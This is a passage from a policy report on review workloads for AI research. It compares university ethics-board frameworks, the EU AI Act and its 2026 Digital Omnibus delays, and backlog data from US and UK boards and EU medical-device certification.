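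The board reviews only one stage at a time. To move to the next stage, a team must file a new application or a modification, with an updated copy of the University of Washington's *SUPPLEMENT Artificial Intelligence*. This form has 26 questions, of which eight apply to every AI project and the rest depend on the stage. Stage 1 has 11 questions, stage 2 has 14 and stage 3 has 13, so a team that takes a model through all three stages gives 38 answers in three submissions.

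The guidance also covers AI that only helps to run a study, for example by transcribing interviews or finding participants. A team using AI this way answers 12 questions, one more than a team training a new model on patients' records. The guidance makes an exception for tools that the university's health system has already approved, if the team uses them for the approved purpose. Reviewers can then avoid repeating the same questions about the same transcription software in every study. Without this exception, the form would bring back much of the workload that comes from using "contains AI" as a trigger.

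The university has also broadened its interpretation of "human subject" to include some research on de-identified data, because AI might re-identify the people in it. As a result, some AI projects that previously needed no board review now need it. This closes part of the gap in the federal rules, but it also brings the board new submissions from teams that only use data.

The staged system's effect on workload depends on how many projects reach the later stages. If 100 AI projects each need two hours of review in stage 1, two in stage 2 and six in stage 3, a board that examines everything at the start spends 1,000 hours. A board that reviews one stage at a time spends 450 hours if half the projects in each stage go on to the next. It reads 175 submissions instead of 100, but an expert consulted only on stages 2 and 3 sees 75 of them. If every project reaches stage 3, the board spends 1,000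 hours plus the time it takes to recall each project when it returns.

There is also no saving for projects that needed no review until the university widened its definition, because all 450 hours are new work. Eto and colleagues give no figure for how many projects stop early, so it is unclear which case is closer to what boards experience.

Washington does not require its AI form when an outside board reviews the study. If that board has no AI questions of its own, a multi-site trial can go through review without them because another institution runs the review.

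### What the Veterans Affairs pilot measured

Before the staged approach spread, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large American hospital system, tried adding questions about AI to its ordinary review. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight questions for researchers. They cover how well the training data represent patients, how the team will deal with bias and protect privacy, and whether volunteers will know about the AI. The last is whether the AI's decisions will affect participants. If so, the researchers must say whether the AI informs a human decision, drives decisions under human oversight, or acts alone.

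The pilot ran at four locations: Washington, D.C., Kansas City, Tampa and Long Beach. In Kansas City, reviewers used the questions on four of the seven AI studies that had gone through review. Makridis and colleagues report that committee members reacted very positively. A neurologist on the Kansas City board said that the questions had helped reviewers "ask the right questions", and no investigator had objected to them. Makridis and colleagues conclude that the questions made review faster, but they give no review times, comparison group or count of how often the answers led a board to change a study.

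The one case the article describes in detail is ambiguous. A company wanted to test a blood test for lung cancer against a standard biopsy. The company's name and the project's name both included "AI", and the protocol did not explain how the company had developed the test or would use patients' scans, so the board assumed that AI was involved. After several rounds of correspondence, it learned that the company had no AI product. The company withdrew the study from that site and tried another, where the project also closed.

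Makridis and colleagues present this as a success because the questions exposed a sponsor that could not explain its own study. That is fair, and a board should want to know what a company plans to do with patients' scans. But as a test of how boards sort projects, the case was a false alarm that took several rounds of letters to clear up. An ordinary request to describe the test and the use of the scans might have achieved the same thing.

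Eto and colleagues, who offer a competing method, object that the pilot recorded how easy reviewers found the assessment, but not whether the questions changed decisions or protected participants better. They also point out that the questions rely on researchers' own assurances. For example, researchers must describe how transparent the AI is, but reviewers get no criterion for judging the answer. The questions also don't help a board choose between exempt, expedited and full-board review.

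The objection about outcomes also applies to Eto and colleagues' own framework. They tested it on invented case studies at meetings with more than 20 institutions and revised it until they were getting few new suggestions. At least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it, including the University of Washington. People at the presentations were grateful, and teams that use the framework report that their reviewers are more confident. This is good evidence that boards find the stages understandable and usable. But a confident reviewer can still put a study in the wrong stage, and a board with no method of its own may adopt the first reasonable one it sees. Eto and colleagues do not report whether boards using the framework miss fewer risky projects or finish reviews sooner.

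The three-stage framework has one advantage that does not depend on such data. It ties the amount of review to the effect of the output, while the Veterans Affairs questions ask about that effect but leave reviewers to interpret it. Washington could now test whether this works in practice by recording the hours spent at each stage, the number of studies that expedited reviewers refer to the full board, and the number later found to have been in the wrong stage.

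### Screening out routine tools on the form

The simplest way to keep reviewers from spending time on transcription software is to screen it out before anyone reads the application. On the University of Michigan's 2026 application form, researchers tick how their study uses AI, and ticking the first box opens no further questions. That box is for studies that use no AI or use it only for supporting tasks, such as summarising literature, helping to write part of the protocol or transcribing team meetings where nobody discusses sensitive information about participants.

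The other boxes cover AI that interacts with participants, AI that analyses their information, and other uses in support of the research. Ticking any of them opens the same four questions: what the technology is, where the applicants got it, whether it keeps learning from new data, and whether the university has approved it for data this sensitive. On this form, a tool counts as approved only if the university's information-security office has been consulted, so the board does not have to make the most technical check alone.

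The form only separates trivial uses of AI from the rest. A chatbot that advises participants leads to the same questions as software that reads scanned questionnaires, so reviewers must tell them apart using the protocol, where researchers have to describe each use in detail. The form also relies on what applicants report, unlike a language model that reads the whole submission and suggests a level of review.

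Michigan puts "no AI" and "supporting tasks only" in the same box, so a team that uses AI to write part of its protocol gives the same answer as a team that uses no AI. The answers therefore cannot show how many studies use AI at all. The shared box avoids many pointless disclosures, but Michigan loses information that would help show whether AI drafting is behind any growth in submissions.

### Projects A, B and C under these rules

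The three research projects from the start of the report come out quite differently.

| Project | Common Rule | University of Washington, if medical | University of Michigan's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: interviews with AI transcription | Often exempt; closer review if a leak could do harm | 12 questions, or none with an approved tool | Four extra questions |
| B: training on past scans without names | Usually no board review | If the wider definition applies, 11 questions and usually expedited review | Four extra questions if the team applies |
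| C: emergency-department trial | Probably full board | 13 questions, expert advice and probably full board | Four extra questions |

Project A's review level depends on the interviews. A study of commuting is likely to be exempt. If the interviews are about drug dealing and the recordings identify people, the study needs at least a limited review of its privacy protections. If it needs ordinary review instead, it can be expedited only if those protections reduce the privacy risk to minimal. The transcription software adds one issue, where the recordings go, and Michigan's question about approved tools covers it.

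Local rules make the most difference to Project B. The hospital removed the patients' names, so under the Common Rule probably nobody has to review it. Washington's board may still want to because, according to its form, software can reconstruct a face from an MRI or CT scan. Removing names may therefore not be enough for head scans. The case for bringing the project to the board is much weaker if the scans are of knees, and the review hours would be better spent on other projects.

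Project C fits none of the exemptions, because the model changes how soon patients see a doctor. Expedited review is also unlikely, because a wrong ranking could delay urgent care and the expedited list generally excludes studies that test whether a medical device works. Under the Common Rule, C would probably go to the full board even if a clerk with a paper checklist did the ranking. The staged framework adds things to ask for, including a way for nurses to overrule the model and a threshold for stopping the trial.

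All of this applies only if C is research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. A hospital that buys the same model and uses it to shorten its own waiting times may not be doing research. No review board would then see the project, and Makridis and colleagues acknowledge that their questions do not yet cover such quality-improvement work. The patients would face the same risk of a wrong ranking, and any check before the model went live would be up to the hospital's own AI committee.

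## How the EU AI Act sorts systems and why its high-risk duties were postponed

The EU's AI Act would cover such a model, because it applies when someone sells an AI system in the EU or puts one into use there. A hospital that builds a tool for its own wards counts as the tool's *provider*, just as a company that sells one does.

The Act covers a huge range of software. In short, it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. All four example projects use software that fits this definition. Fitting it brings a system under the Act, but the duties that follow depend on what the system is for.

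### Banned uses

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that the Act now bans, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and building face-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which took effect on December 2, 2026, covers systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

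Whether the Act bans a system can depend on how it is used. An employer may not use software that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Using the same software on customers in a shop would be legal but high-risk.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because its use is on a list. The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under certain EU safety laws, such as those on toys and medical devices. It applies only if an outside body must check the product.

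The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, user assistance, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone. A model that guides a surgical robot's arm is still a safety component, but a chatbot that explains the robot's menus is one only if a wrong answer could hurt a patient. The Omnibus also exempted machinery from most of the Act's high-risk rules, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's separate machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

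The other route is the list in Annex III, though Article 6(3) lets some systems off. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
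- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human judgement without proper review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment that is on the list.

A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which roughly means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics or behaviour.

The provider decides whether the exception applies, without advance approval from any authority. It must write down its reasoning before selling the system and show it to national authorities on request. It must also enter the system in an EU database. The Commission had wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley. Authorities can sample the entries to look for systems wrongly treated as exempt, which they would otherwise have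 to find on the open market.

The provider also determines what a system is for, through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Act therefore has the same weakness as the University of Michigan's form, because the person who fills in the answers has an interest in the result. Clear examples would reduce honest mistakes, and the Act gave the Commission until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines with a full list of examples. At the end of July, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* still pointed companies to a draft.

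### Transparency duties and everything else

Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must label them, and AI-generated content must carry marks that other software can detect. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks. Nobody reviews these systems before release, so the duties take up outside reviewers' time only if an authority later investigates.

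Other systems carry almost no duties. Providers and the organisations that use their systems, which the Act calls *deployers*, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus, they had to ensure, as far as they could, that this understanding was sufficient. The Commission's overview puts most AI systems in the low-risk tiers.

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie many products, have separate rules. Their providers must document the models and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also manage large-scale risks.

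### Who checks a high-risk system

Biometric systems are the only listed uses that currently involve notified bodies, according to the European Parliament and Council. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits, or infer their emotions.

For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure that the product's own safety law requires, and the Act's requirements become part of it. A notified body that already examines a medical device also examines the AI inside it. This avoids a second assessment by another organisation, but each assessment takes longer and needs someone who understands machine learning.

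Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without a notified body, if it follows *harmonised standards*. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a product built to them complies with the law. The Omnibus keeps this option, but the manufacturer must also have followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, for all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, manufacturers who want to use this option will have to go to a notified body. Late standards therefore leave companies unsure what to do and add to the notified bodies' workload.

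Suppose companies bring 1,000 AI systems to market in a year. Of these, 870 are not high-risk, 100 are high-risk because of a listed use that the provider assesses alone, 5 are biometric, and 25 are in regulated products. Notified bodies, the outside reviewers, would assess at most 30 systems. If containing AI were enough to require their review, they would assess all 1,000. They avoid 870 of the other 970 assessments because the Act sorts systems by use, and 100 because it lets providers assess their own high-risk systems. National authorities can still investigate those 100 systems after they go on sale, so part of the work moves to after the sale and to different staff.

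### Projects A to D under the Act

Two exclusions keep much research outside the Act. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use, but not testing in real-world conditions.

| Project | Does the Act apply? | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
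| A: interviews with AI transcription | Yes, with few duties | None |
| B: training on past scans | No, while it is research | None under the Act |
| C: emergency-department trial | Yes, unless the model exists solely for research | Real-world testing rules for the trial, then a conformity assessment before sale |
| D: ranking job applicants | Yes, as a high-risk system | The provider's own assessment |

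Project A uses an ordinary commercial tool, so the exclusion for purpose-built research systems does not apply. The exclusion would make little difference, because transcription is not a listed high-risk use and any duty to mark AI-generated text falls on the software's maker. If the tool also judged from a speaker's voice whether they were upset, it would be an emotion-recognition system and therefore high-risk.

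Project B is the clearest case for exclusion from the Act, since the researchers are developing a model that nobody yet sells or uses. Other EU law, including data protection law, still applies. If the model later becomes a high-risk product, its provider must show that the scans used to train it were relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom doctors will use it. A team that ignored this during research might have to start again with different scans.

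Project C is harder to classify. The trial involves real patients, so the exclusion for early testing doesn't cover it. The researchers could argue that they built the model solely for science, but the hospital is also using it to decide whom to treat first. The European Commission acknowledged in its Omnibus proposal that people wanted guidance on how the research exclusions work in practice, including for medical devices, and promised to prioritize it.

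If the Act applies, the trial can go ahead under its rules for real-world testing, which require a testing plan. A test that follows these rules does not count as putting the system on the market, so the conformity assessment can wait until afterwards. The rules used to cover only listed uses, but since the Omnibus they also cover high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ethics committees keep their role under other laws.

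Emergency triage is a listed use, so the provider would normally assess C's model before sale. If the model is also a medical device that needs a notified body, it falls under both routes, and the Omnibus clarifies that the medical device procedure takes precedence. The same distinction applies to a hospital that starts using its own model without a trial.

Project D is high-risk, and its maker cannot use the exception because ranking applicants by their characteristics is a form of profiling. The maker does its own assessment of the tool, so the requirements on data, testing and risk management protect applicants only if the company applies them honestly or an authority checks. An American company that sells the tool to employers in the EU has the same duties.

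### Missed deadlines

The original Act would have applied the high-risk duties to listed uses from August 2, 2026 and to regulated products a year later. Companies needed standards by then, and notified bodies needed authorities to designate them.

In May 2023, the Commission asked the two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard came out that month. It covers how providers manage quality, a separate duty from the requirements for the systems themselves. The other standards were still in development.

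National governments were late too. Each had until August 2, 2025, to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, including one to designate notified bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of their progress, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing or had not yet written their choices into law. Germany's implementing law cleared the upper house of its parliament only in 2026. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, then called in *KI-MIG* for authorities to build up their capacity quickly.

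These delays add up because each step has to wait for the one before it. A government names an authority, the authority examines and designates an organisation, and the organisation can then start assessing systems. Hiring more assessors doesn't help a testing company that is still waiting for its government to name the authority.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed a postponement on November 19, 2025. The proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to whether standards and conformity assessment were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for listed uses, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Parliament voted on its amendments in March 2026. Negotiators hoped for a deal in late April but could not agree on the list of product safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

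Parliament approved the Omnibus on June 16, 2026, and the Council did so on June 29, according to the law's own footnote. Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also carries the June 16 date, so the research service's timeline is wrong to say the law passed on May 29. The law was signed on July 8, the date in its title, and entered into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

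The final law drops the link to readiness and sets fixed dates. The duties start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses, 16 months later than planned, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned.

If a provider has put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. This exemption protects notified bodies from a rush of existing products on the first day. It also gives the maker of Project D a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Frequent updates may end the exemption early, depending on how strictly authorities interpret "significant".

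### The shortage of notified bodies

The Omnibus lets organisations that already certify products under EU safety laws certify the AI in those products for 18 months from July 27, 2026. An authority must already have checked that they meet some of the Act's requirements, such as independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the Act itself by January 28, 2028. An organisation that applies on the last day will have about six months to be designated before the product duties begin.

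The law also makes it easier to apply for designation. Where the product law allows it, an organisation can apply once for designation under both laws and use its existing certificates as support. An organisation that covers several product laws applies only once. Each designation now includes codes for the kinds of product and technology the organisation may assess, so one with a code only for medical devices cannot certify an emotion-recognition system.

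Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects this to be too late. It says designation can begin only after further EU and national legal acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and have them assess every AI medical device that needs a certificate. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks, differences between countries and a "failed implementation" for medical devices. It also expects the missing standards to complicate each assessment. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* had reported similar concerns about countries that were slow to appoint designating authorities.

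Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, and pessimistic forecasts help them get it. But they know how long designation takes, and the EU's last overhaul of medical-device rules produced a long queue for certificates. The forecast also uses dates that anyone can check.

A firm count of the bodies designated under the Act is hard to find. If Team-NB's timetable is right, no medical-device body has yet completed the designation process. The German testing company DEKRA was the first to gain accreditation for auditing biometric AI under the Act, according to *EU's AI Watchdog*, a report on the minor news site BriefGlance. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but a national authority must also designate DEKRA before it can issue certificates under the Act.

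### Thirty-six people for general-purpose models

The Commission's AI Office checks general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, request access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Just before these powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating the models had 36 staff.

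Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Parliament earlier in the year that the safety unit had more than 40 people and the whole office more than 140. The difference from the earlier count of 36 for the safety unit is too small to matter. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people around the start of August, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. If every new post were filled, the two units would have about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030, as Lawfare reported.

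There are far fewer leading general-purpose models than products built on them, so a small expert team could do a lot of good. A flaw it finds in one model may be present in thousands of applications, and notified bodies would not have to find it again in each one. The team does not have to approve models before release, so a slow evaluation does not delay a launch, but it may finish after millions of people have started using the model.

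The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The Omnibus gave the office sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks it to look into one of these systems, it must say within four months whether it will act. When such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission must give the work to notified bodies, which adds to their queue. The law requires adequate resources for the office but leaves the amount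 to the EU's normal budget process. The office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, but only after it has done the work.

### Was the delay justified?

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were late. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what the requirements meant, at greater cost and with different results, and there would have been no authorities to correct the mistakes.

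The case for postponement is strongest for regulated products. A manufacturer whose device needs a certificate cannot sell it until a notified body has assessed it. Under the original timetable, AI devices would have needed such assessments from August 2027, perhaps half a year after the designation of notified bodies could begin. Patients could have lost access to useful devices because of a queue unrelated to the devices' safety.

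A shortage of notified bodies is a poor reason to delay the rules for listed uses, since providers assess nearly all of those systems themselves. The lack of standards is a more valid reason, but a company can test a hiring tool for bias and document its data without waiting for CEN and CENELEC. The delay leaves job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients without the rules' protection for another 16 months. Lawmakers could have delayed the rules only for biometric systems and the products that need outside assessment, and applied them to the other listed uses on time, perhaps with lower fines at first. But companies would then have faced duties in countries where no authority was ready to answer their questions.

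In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while giving the EU more time. The criticism is fair for listed uses, where the requirements stay much the same and only start later. It is less fair for products, since the narrower definition of a safety component and the removal of machinery should reduce the number of assessments that notified bodies have to do under the Act.

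The fixed dates give companies something to plan around, which the Commission's conditional version did not. They also remove the protection the condition offered if the standards were delayed again. In October 2026, 14 months before the first date, only the quality-management standard had been published.

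## Whether review bodies are backlogged

The notified bodies' warning about AI medical devices is about a queue that has not formed yet. Evidence on whether queues already exist comes from the records many review bodies publish of how many submissions they handle and how quickly, and from research asking reviewers and managers whether they can cope. The records show no general backlog at research boards, but they do show a long queue for medical-device certificates in the EU, which has begun to ease. Reviewers and managers describe more strain than the records show, especially over AI. The records don't list AI projects separately, so they cannot settle the matter.

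### American boards in 2026

The review board at Boston University decided on 122 new studies in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction*. About two-thirds were exempt, a quarter went through expedited review, and nine went to the full board. The median time to a decision was 22 days for full-board studies, seven for exempt ones and five for expedited ones. Exempt studies have the least to check but took slightly longer than expedited ones, so these times probably depend more on when someone opens the file than on how long it takes to read.

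The University of Colorado Colorado Springs approved 195 new applications in the year covered by its *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026*, up 28% from 152 in its *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The average exempt or expedited review still took about as long, at 12.5 working days compared with 12 a year earlier. Reviewers took an average of 9.6 working days to respond or ask for revisions, up from seven days the year before. If the earlier figure is also in working days, reviewers slowed by more than a third, and researchers probably kept the total time nearly unchanged by answering faster or needing fewer rounds of revision.

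Virginia Commonwealth University was slower. Its *HRPP Metrics for January* gives a median of 43 days for exempt and expedited studies in January 2026, 34.5 in February and 18 in March. The drop suggests that the board was working off a backlog, but the number of such studies also fell, from 26 to 12 a month. The charts do not show whether each month's figures cover the studies submitted that month or the studies decided that month. If they cover submissions, the March median would leave out any studies still under review when the university drew up the charts, and so would come only from the quick ones.

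| Board | New studies | Exempt | Expedited | Full board | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University, third quarter of 2026 | 122 | 66% | 26% | 7% | Medians of 7, 5 and 22 days |
| UCCS, fiscal year 2026 | 195 | 67% | 23% | 3% | Mean of 12.5 working days for exempt and expedited |
| VCU, January to March 2026 | 62 | 90% with expedited | – | 10% | Monthly medians of 18 to 43 days for exempt and expedited, about 32 and 41 for full board |

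Brigham Young University warns researchers in *IRB Metrics* (2026) that reviews may take longer in March, April and September, when submissions peak. Figures from a single quarter are therefore a poor guide to the trend.

AAHRPP, the American accreditor of programmes that protect research participants, provides a wider benchmark. In 2022 the median across its programmes was 42 days for full-board approval, 18 for expedited and 10 for exempt studies. Indiana University publishes these figures beside its own, which in three successive quarters ranged from 14 to 39 days for full-board studies and from 17 to 22.5 for expedited ones. Boston University was faster than the benchmark at all three levels. Faster boards may be more likely to publish their times, so this comparison may make American boards as a group look faster than they are.

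New studies are also a small part of what boards handle. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, received 2,347 submissions for its own board between April and June 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Dashboard Report*. Only 314 were new studies, and 1,265 were changes to approved ones. Its *ISMMS 2025 Annual Dashboard Report* shows about five expedited changes for every new expedited study. VCU's board handled 233 changes and 62 new studies in three months. AI projects change often, so they add to the largest part of a board's work, which turnaround times for new studies don't cover.

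A study still faces a local wait when another institution's board reviews it, as the single-board rule requires for many multi-site trials. Mount Sinai's researchers made 66 requests to use an outside board in the same quarter. The hospital system took a median of 31 days to confirm that it would rely on the outside board, and the median time to a decision letter was 78 days.

None of these boards reports AI projects separately. UCCS breaks its applications down by college and department, and Mount Sinai separates the time a study spends with the board's office from the time it spends with the research team. AAHRPP, the accreditor, collects review times, staffing, budgets and audit results for its *Metrics on HRPP Performance*, but has no AI category. Boards that now ask about AI on their forms, such as the University of Washington's, could count their AI projects from the answers they already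 have.

### British committees since 2018

In the UK, the Health Research Authority runs ethics review for health and social care research and publishes yearly counts in its *Research Ethics Committee review*. Committees gave a final opinion on 5,276 studies in 2018, 4,417 in 2020 and 3,869 in 2024. The authority attributes the fall to a move towards large multi-site studies and to changes in student research in the National Health Service (NHS). In 2025 the count rose by 3%, to 3,990.

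Median review times fell slightly between 2018 and 2025, from 32 days to 29 for company-sponsored studies and from 30 to 28 for others, against a target of 60. British committees therefore received fewer studies and took no longer to review them in the years when AI spread through medical research. The Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) reports 21,407 changes to approved studies in 2025, about the same as the 21,266 in 2024.

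These steady times depend on a lot of unpaid work. Committee members in England volunteered more than 75,000 hours in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Performance report 2024-25*. Even if they had reviewed every UK study that year, they would have spent about 19 hours on each, though some of the time went on changes to earlier studies. The total averages roughly two working weeks for each of the nearly 1,000 volunteers. Extra work on AI projects could lead to more unpaid evenings or resignations before it lengthened turnaround times.

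Britain also had a small surge in applications for its lighter review track, in which a sub-committee uses email or online review for studies that raise no material ethical issues. According to the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review*, these applications ran about 30% above normal between August and November 2023. The median time rose to 26 days in the last quarter of that year, above the target of 21, and returned to normal in the next quarter. A queue with some spare capacity should recover like this soon after a surge ends.

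AI was probably not the main cause of the rise. In a pilot over the summer of 2023, the Health Research Authority stopped checking whether studies booked for the lighter track belonged there, according to its *Findings from the online user satisfaction survey*. Studies that staff would once have moved to a full meeting stayed on the lighter track, which may account for part of the rise.

### The EU queue for medical-device certificates

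Medical devices have the best-recorded certification queue. A 2017 EU regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, set stricter requirements and obliged manufacturers to get new certificates even for many devices long on sale. The *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), conducted by the Austrian National Public Health Institute for the European Commission, regularly surveys the notified bodies that issue the certificates. All 53 replied to the latest round, which covers the period up to February 28, 2026. Of these, 52 certify devices under this regulation, and the other covers only laboratory tests, which have their own regulation and a much smaller queue.

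| Year to October | New applications | Certificates issued | Applications minus certificates since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9,726 | 3,609 | 12,247 |
| 2024 | 10,191 | 4,898 | 17,540 |
| 2025 | 5,070 | 7,010 | 15,600 |

For two years, the bodies received applications at more than twice the rate they issued certificates, and the queue grew as it does for the overloaded board in the queue model. In the third year they issued more certificates than they received applications. But one body changed its counting method that year, which lowered the application count, so the safest conclusion is that applications and certificates had become roughly balanced.

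The last column overstates the number of files waiting. It includes requests to change existing certificates (9,724 by February 2026) and applications that companies later withdrew. One application can also lead to several certificates. As a check, if bodies issue about 7,000 certificates a year and each takes 13 to 18 months, then by Little's law between 7,600 and 10,500 should be in progress at any time, which is still more than a year's work.

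Of the notified bodies that had issued certificates for a manufacturer's quality system, 62% said a new certificate takes 13 to 18 months. Devices that also need a product certificate take longer, and 41% of bodies said these take more than 18 months. These times are counted from when the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract. About a third of files had already waited more than two months for that signature, and 1,325 had waited more than six months.

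### Why the device queue eased

Growth in capacity is part of the explanation. The EU had 18 notified bodies designated under the regulation in 2020 and 52 in 2025, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025*. New bodies and newly trained staff take time to reach full output, which fits the near-doubling of yearly certificates between 2023 and 2025.

Lawmakers also extended the deadline for replacing older certificates, many of which were due to expire in May 2024, when thousands of devices would still have been in the queue. Regulation 2023/607, which the EU adopted in March 2023, let these devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. To qualify, manufacturers had to apply for a new certificate by May 26, 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by that September. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase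 between consecutive surveys, and then slowed sharply. The extension spread the same work over more years and prevented the queue from taking devices off the market.

Demand then fell, partly because manufacturers dropped some devices, which patients can no longer get. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, in which more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules. Team-NB's members also expect submissions to keep falling until lawmakers have voted on a revision of the regulation, presumably because some manufacturers would rather wait for easier rules.

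Eglovitch describes the slowdown as a drop in growth, with certificates doubling in 2023 and again in 2024, then growing 45% in 2025. Those percentages compare running totals, whose percentage growth almost always slows as they get larger. The number of certificates that Team-NB's members issued each year is more informative, and it fell from 5,665 in 2024 to 5,161 in 2025, including certificates for laboratory tests. The Austrian institute's figures, which cover all bodies, show output still rising in the year to October 2025. Applications fell in both surveys.

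Notified bodies rarely refuse applicants for lack of resources, which was a reason in only 30 of the 989 refusals by February 2026. They more often refused because the device was outside the range they may certify (156) or because the application was incomplete (131). Incomplete applications slow the queue even when they are not refused, and only 14 of the 52 bodies judged more than half of the applications they received to be complete on arrival.

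About two-thirds of notified bodies appear to have thought that at most half of their device files were complete, according to Team-NB's survey. The claim that 65% of device files lack at least half of the required information seems to come from misreading this survey. Its percentages appear to be shares of notified bodies, not of files, because the four figures for laboratory tests in 2025 (42%, 25%, 17% and 17%) are rounded twelfths, as the answers of a dozen bodies would be. Even so, the bodies spend a lot of time requesting missing documents.

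The bodies have since cut staff. Team-NB's members had 8% fewer employees assessing devices in 2025 than a year earlier and 21% fewer contractors, the first fall in more than a decade. Team-NB says the layoffs were forced, that training a new assessor takes 12 to 18 months, and that some bodies may close. As a trade association it has reason to press for faster decisions on the revision, but its members are unlikely to have cut trained assessors just to support that case.

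The AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices start in August 2028. A review body that wants newly trained assessors by then must hire them between February and August 2027, when its ordinary workload, and so its income, may still be low. The device survey has no separate count of AI devices, so a body cannot use it to estimate how many people to hire.

### What reviewers report

The most direct evidence that AI projects cause backlogs comes from Tanzania. For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026) interviewed 15 committee members and the heads of ten committee offices between October 2023 and June 2024 about what made it hard to oversee health research that uses AI. The head of one office said that AI studies often led to backlogs, especially when outside reviewers were unavailable. Other interviewees described extra meetings,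 repeated reminders to reviewers, procedures that do not mention AI, and a database that was not built for such studies.

This is the pattern the queue model predicts for a scarce specialist, but it is one person's description, and the study has no records of waiting times. The article also prints the remark in two wordings, so neither may be exactly what the person said. A lack of money appears to cause delays regardless of AI. One committee member said that some protocols went unreviewed for two or three months when funds were short, and another said that their committee could not meet regularly without money for members' stipends. The interview guide put particular emphasis on AI, and people asked about AI will tend to mention it.

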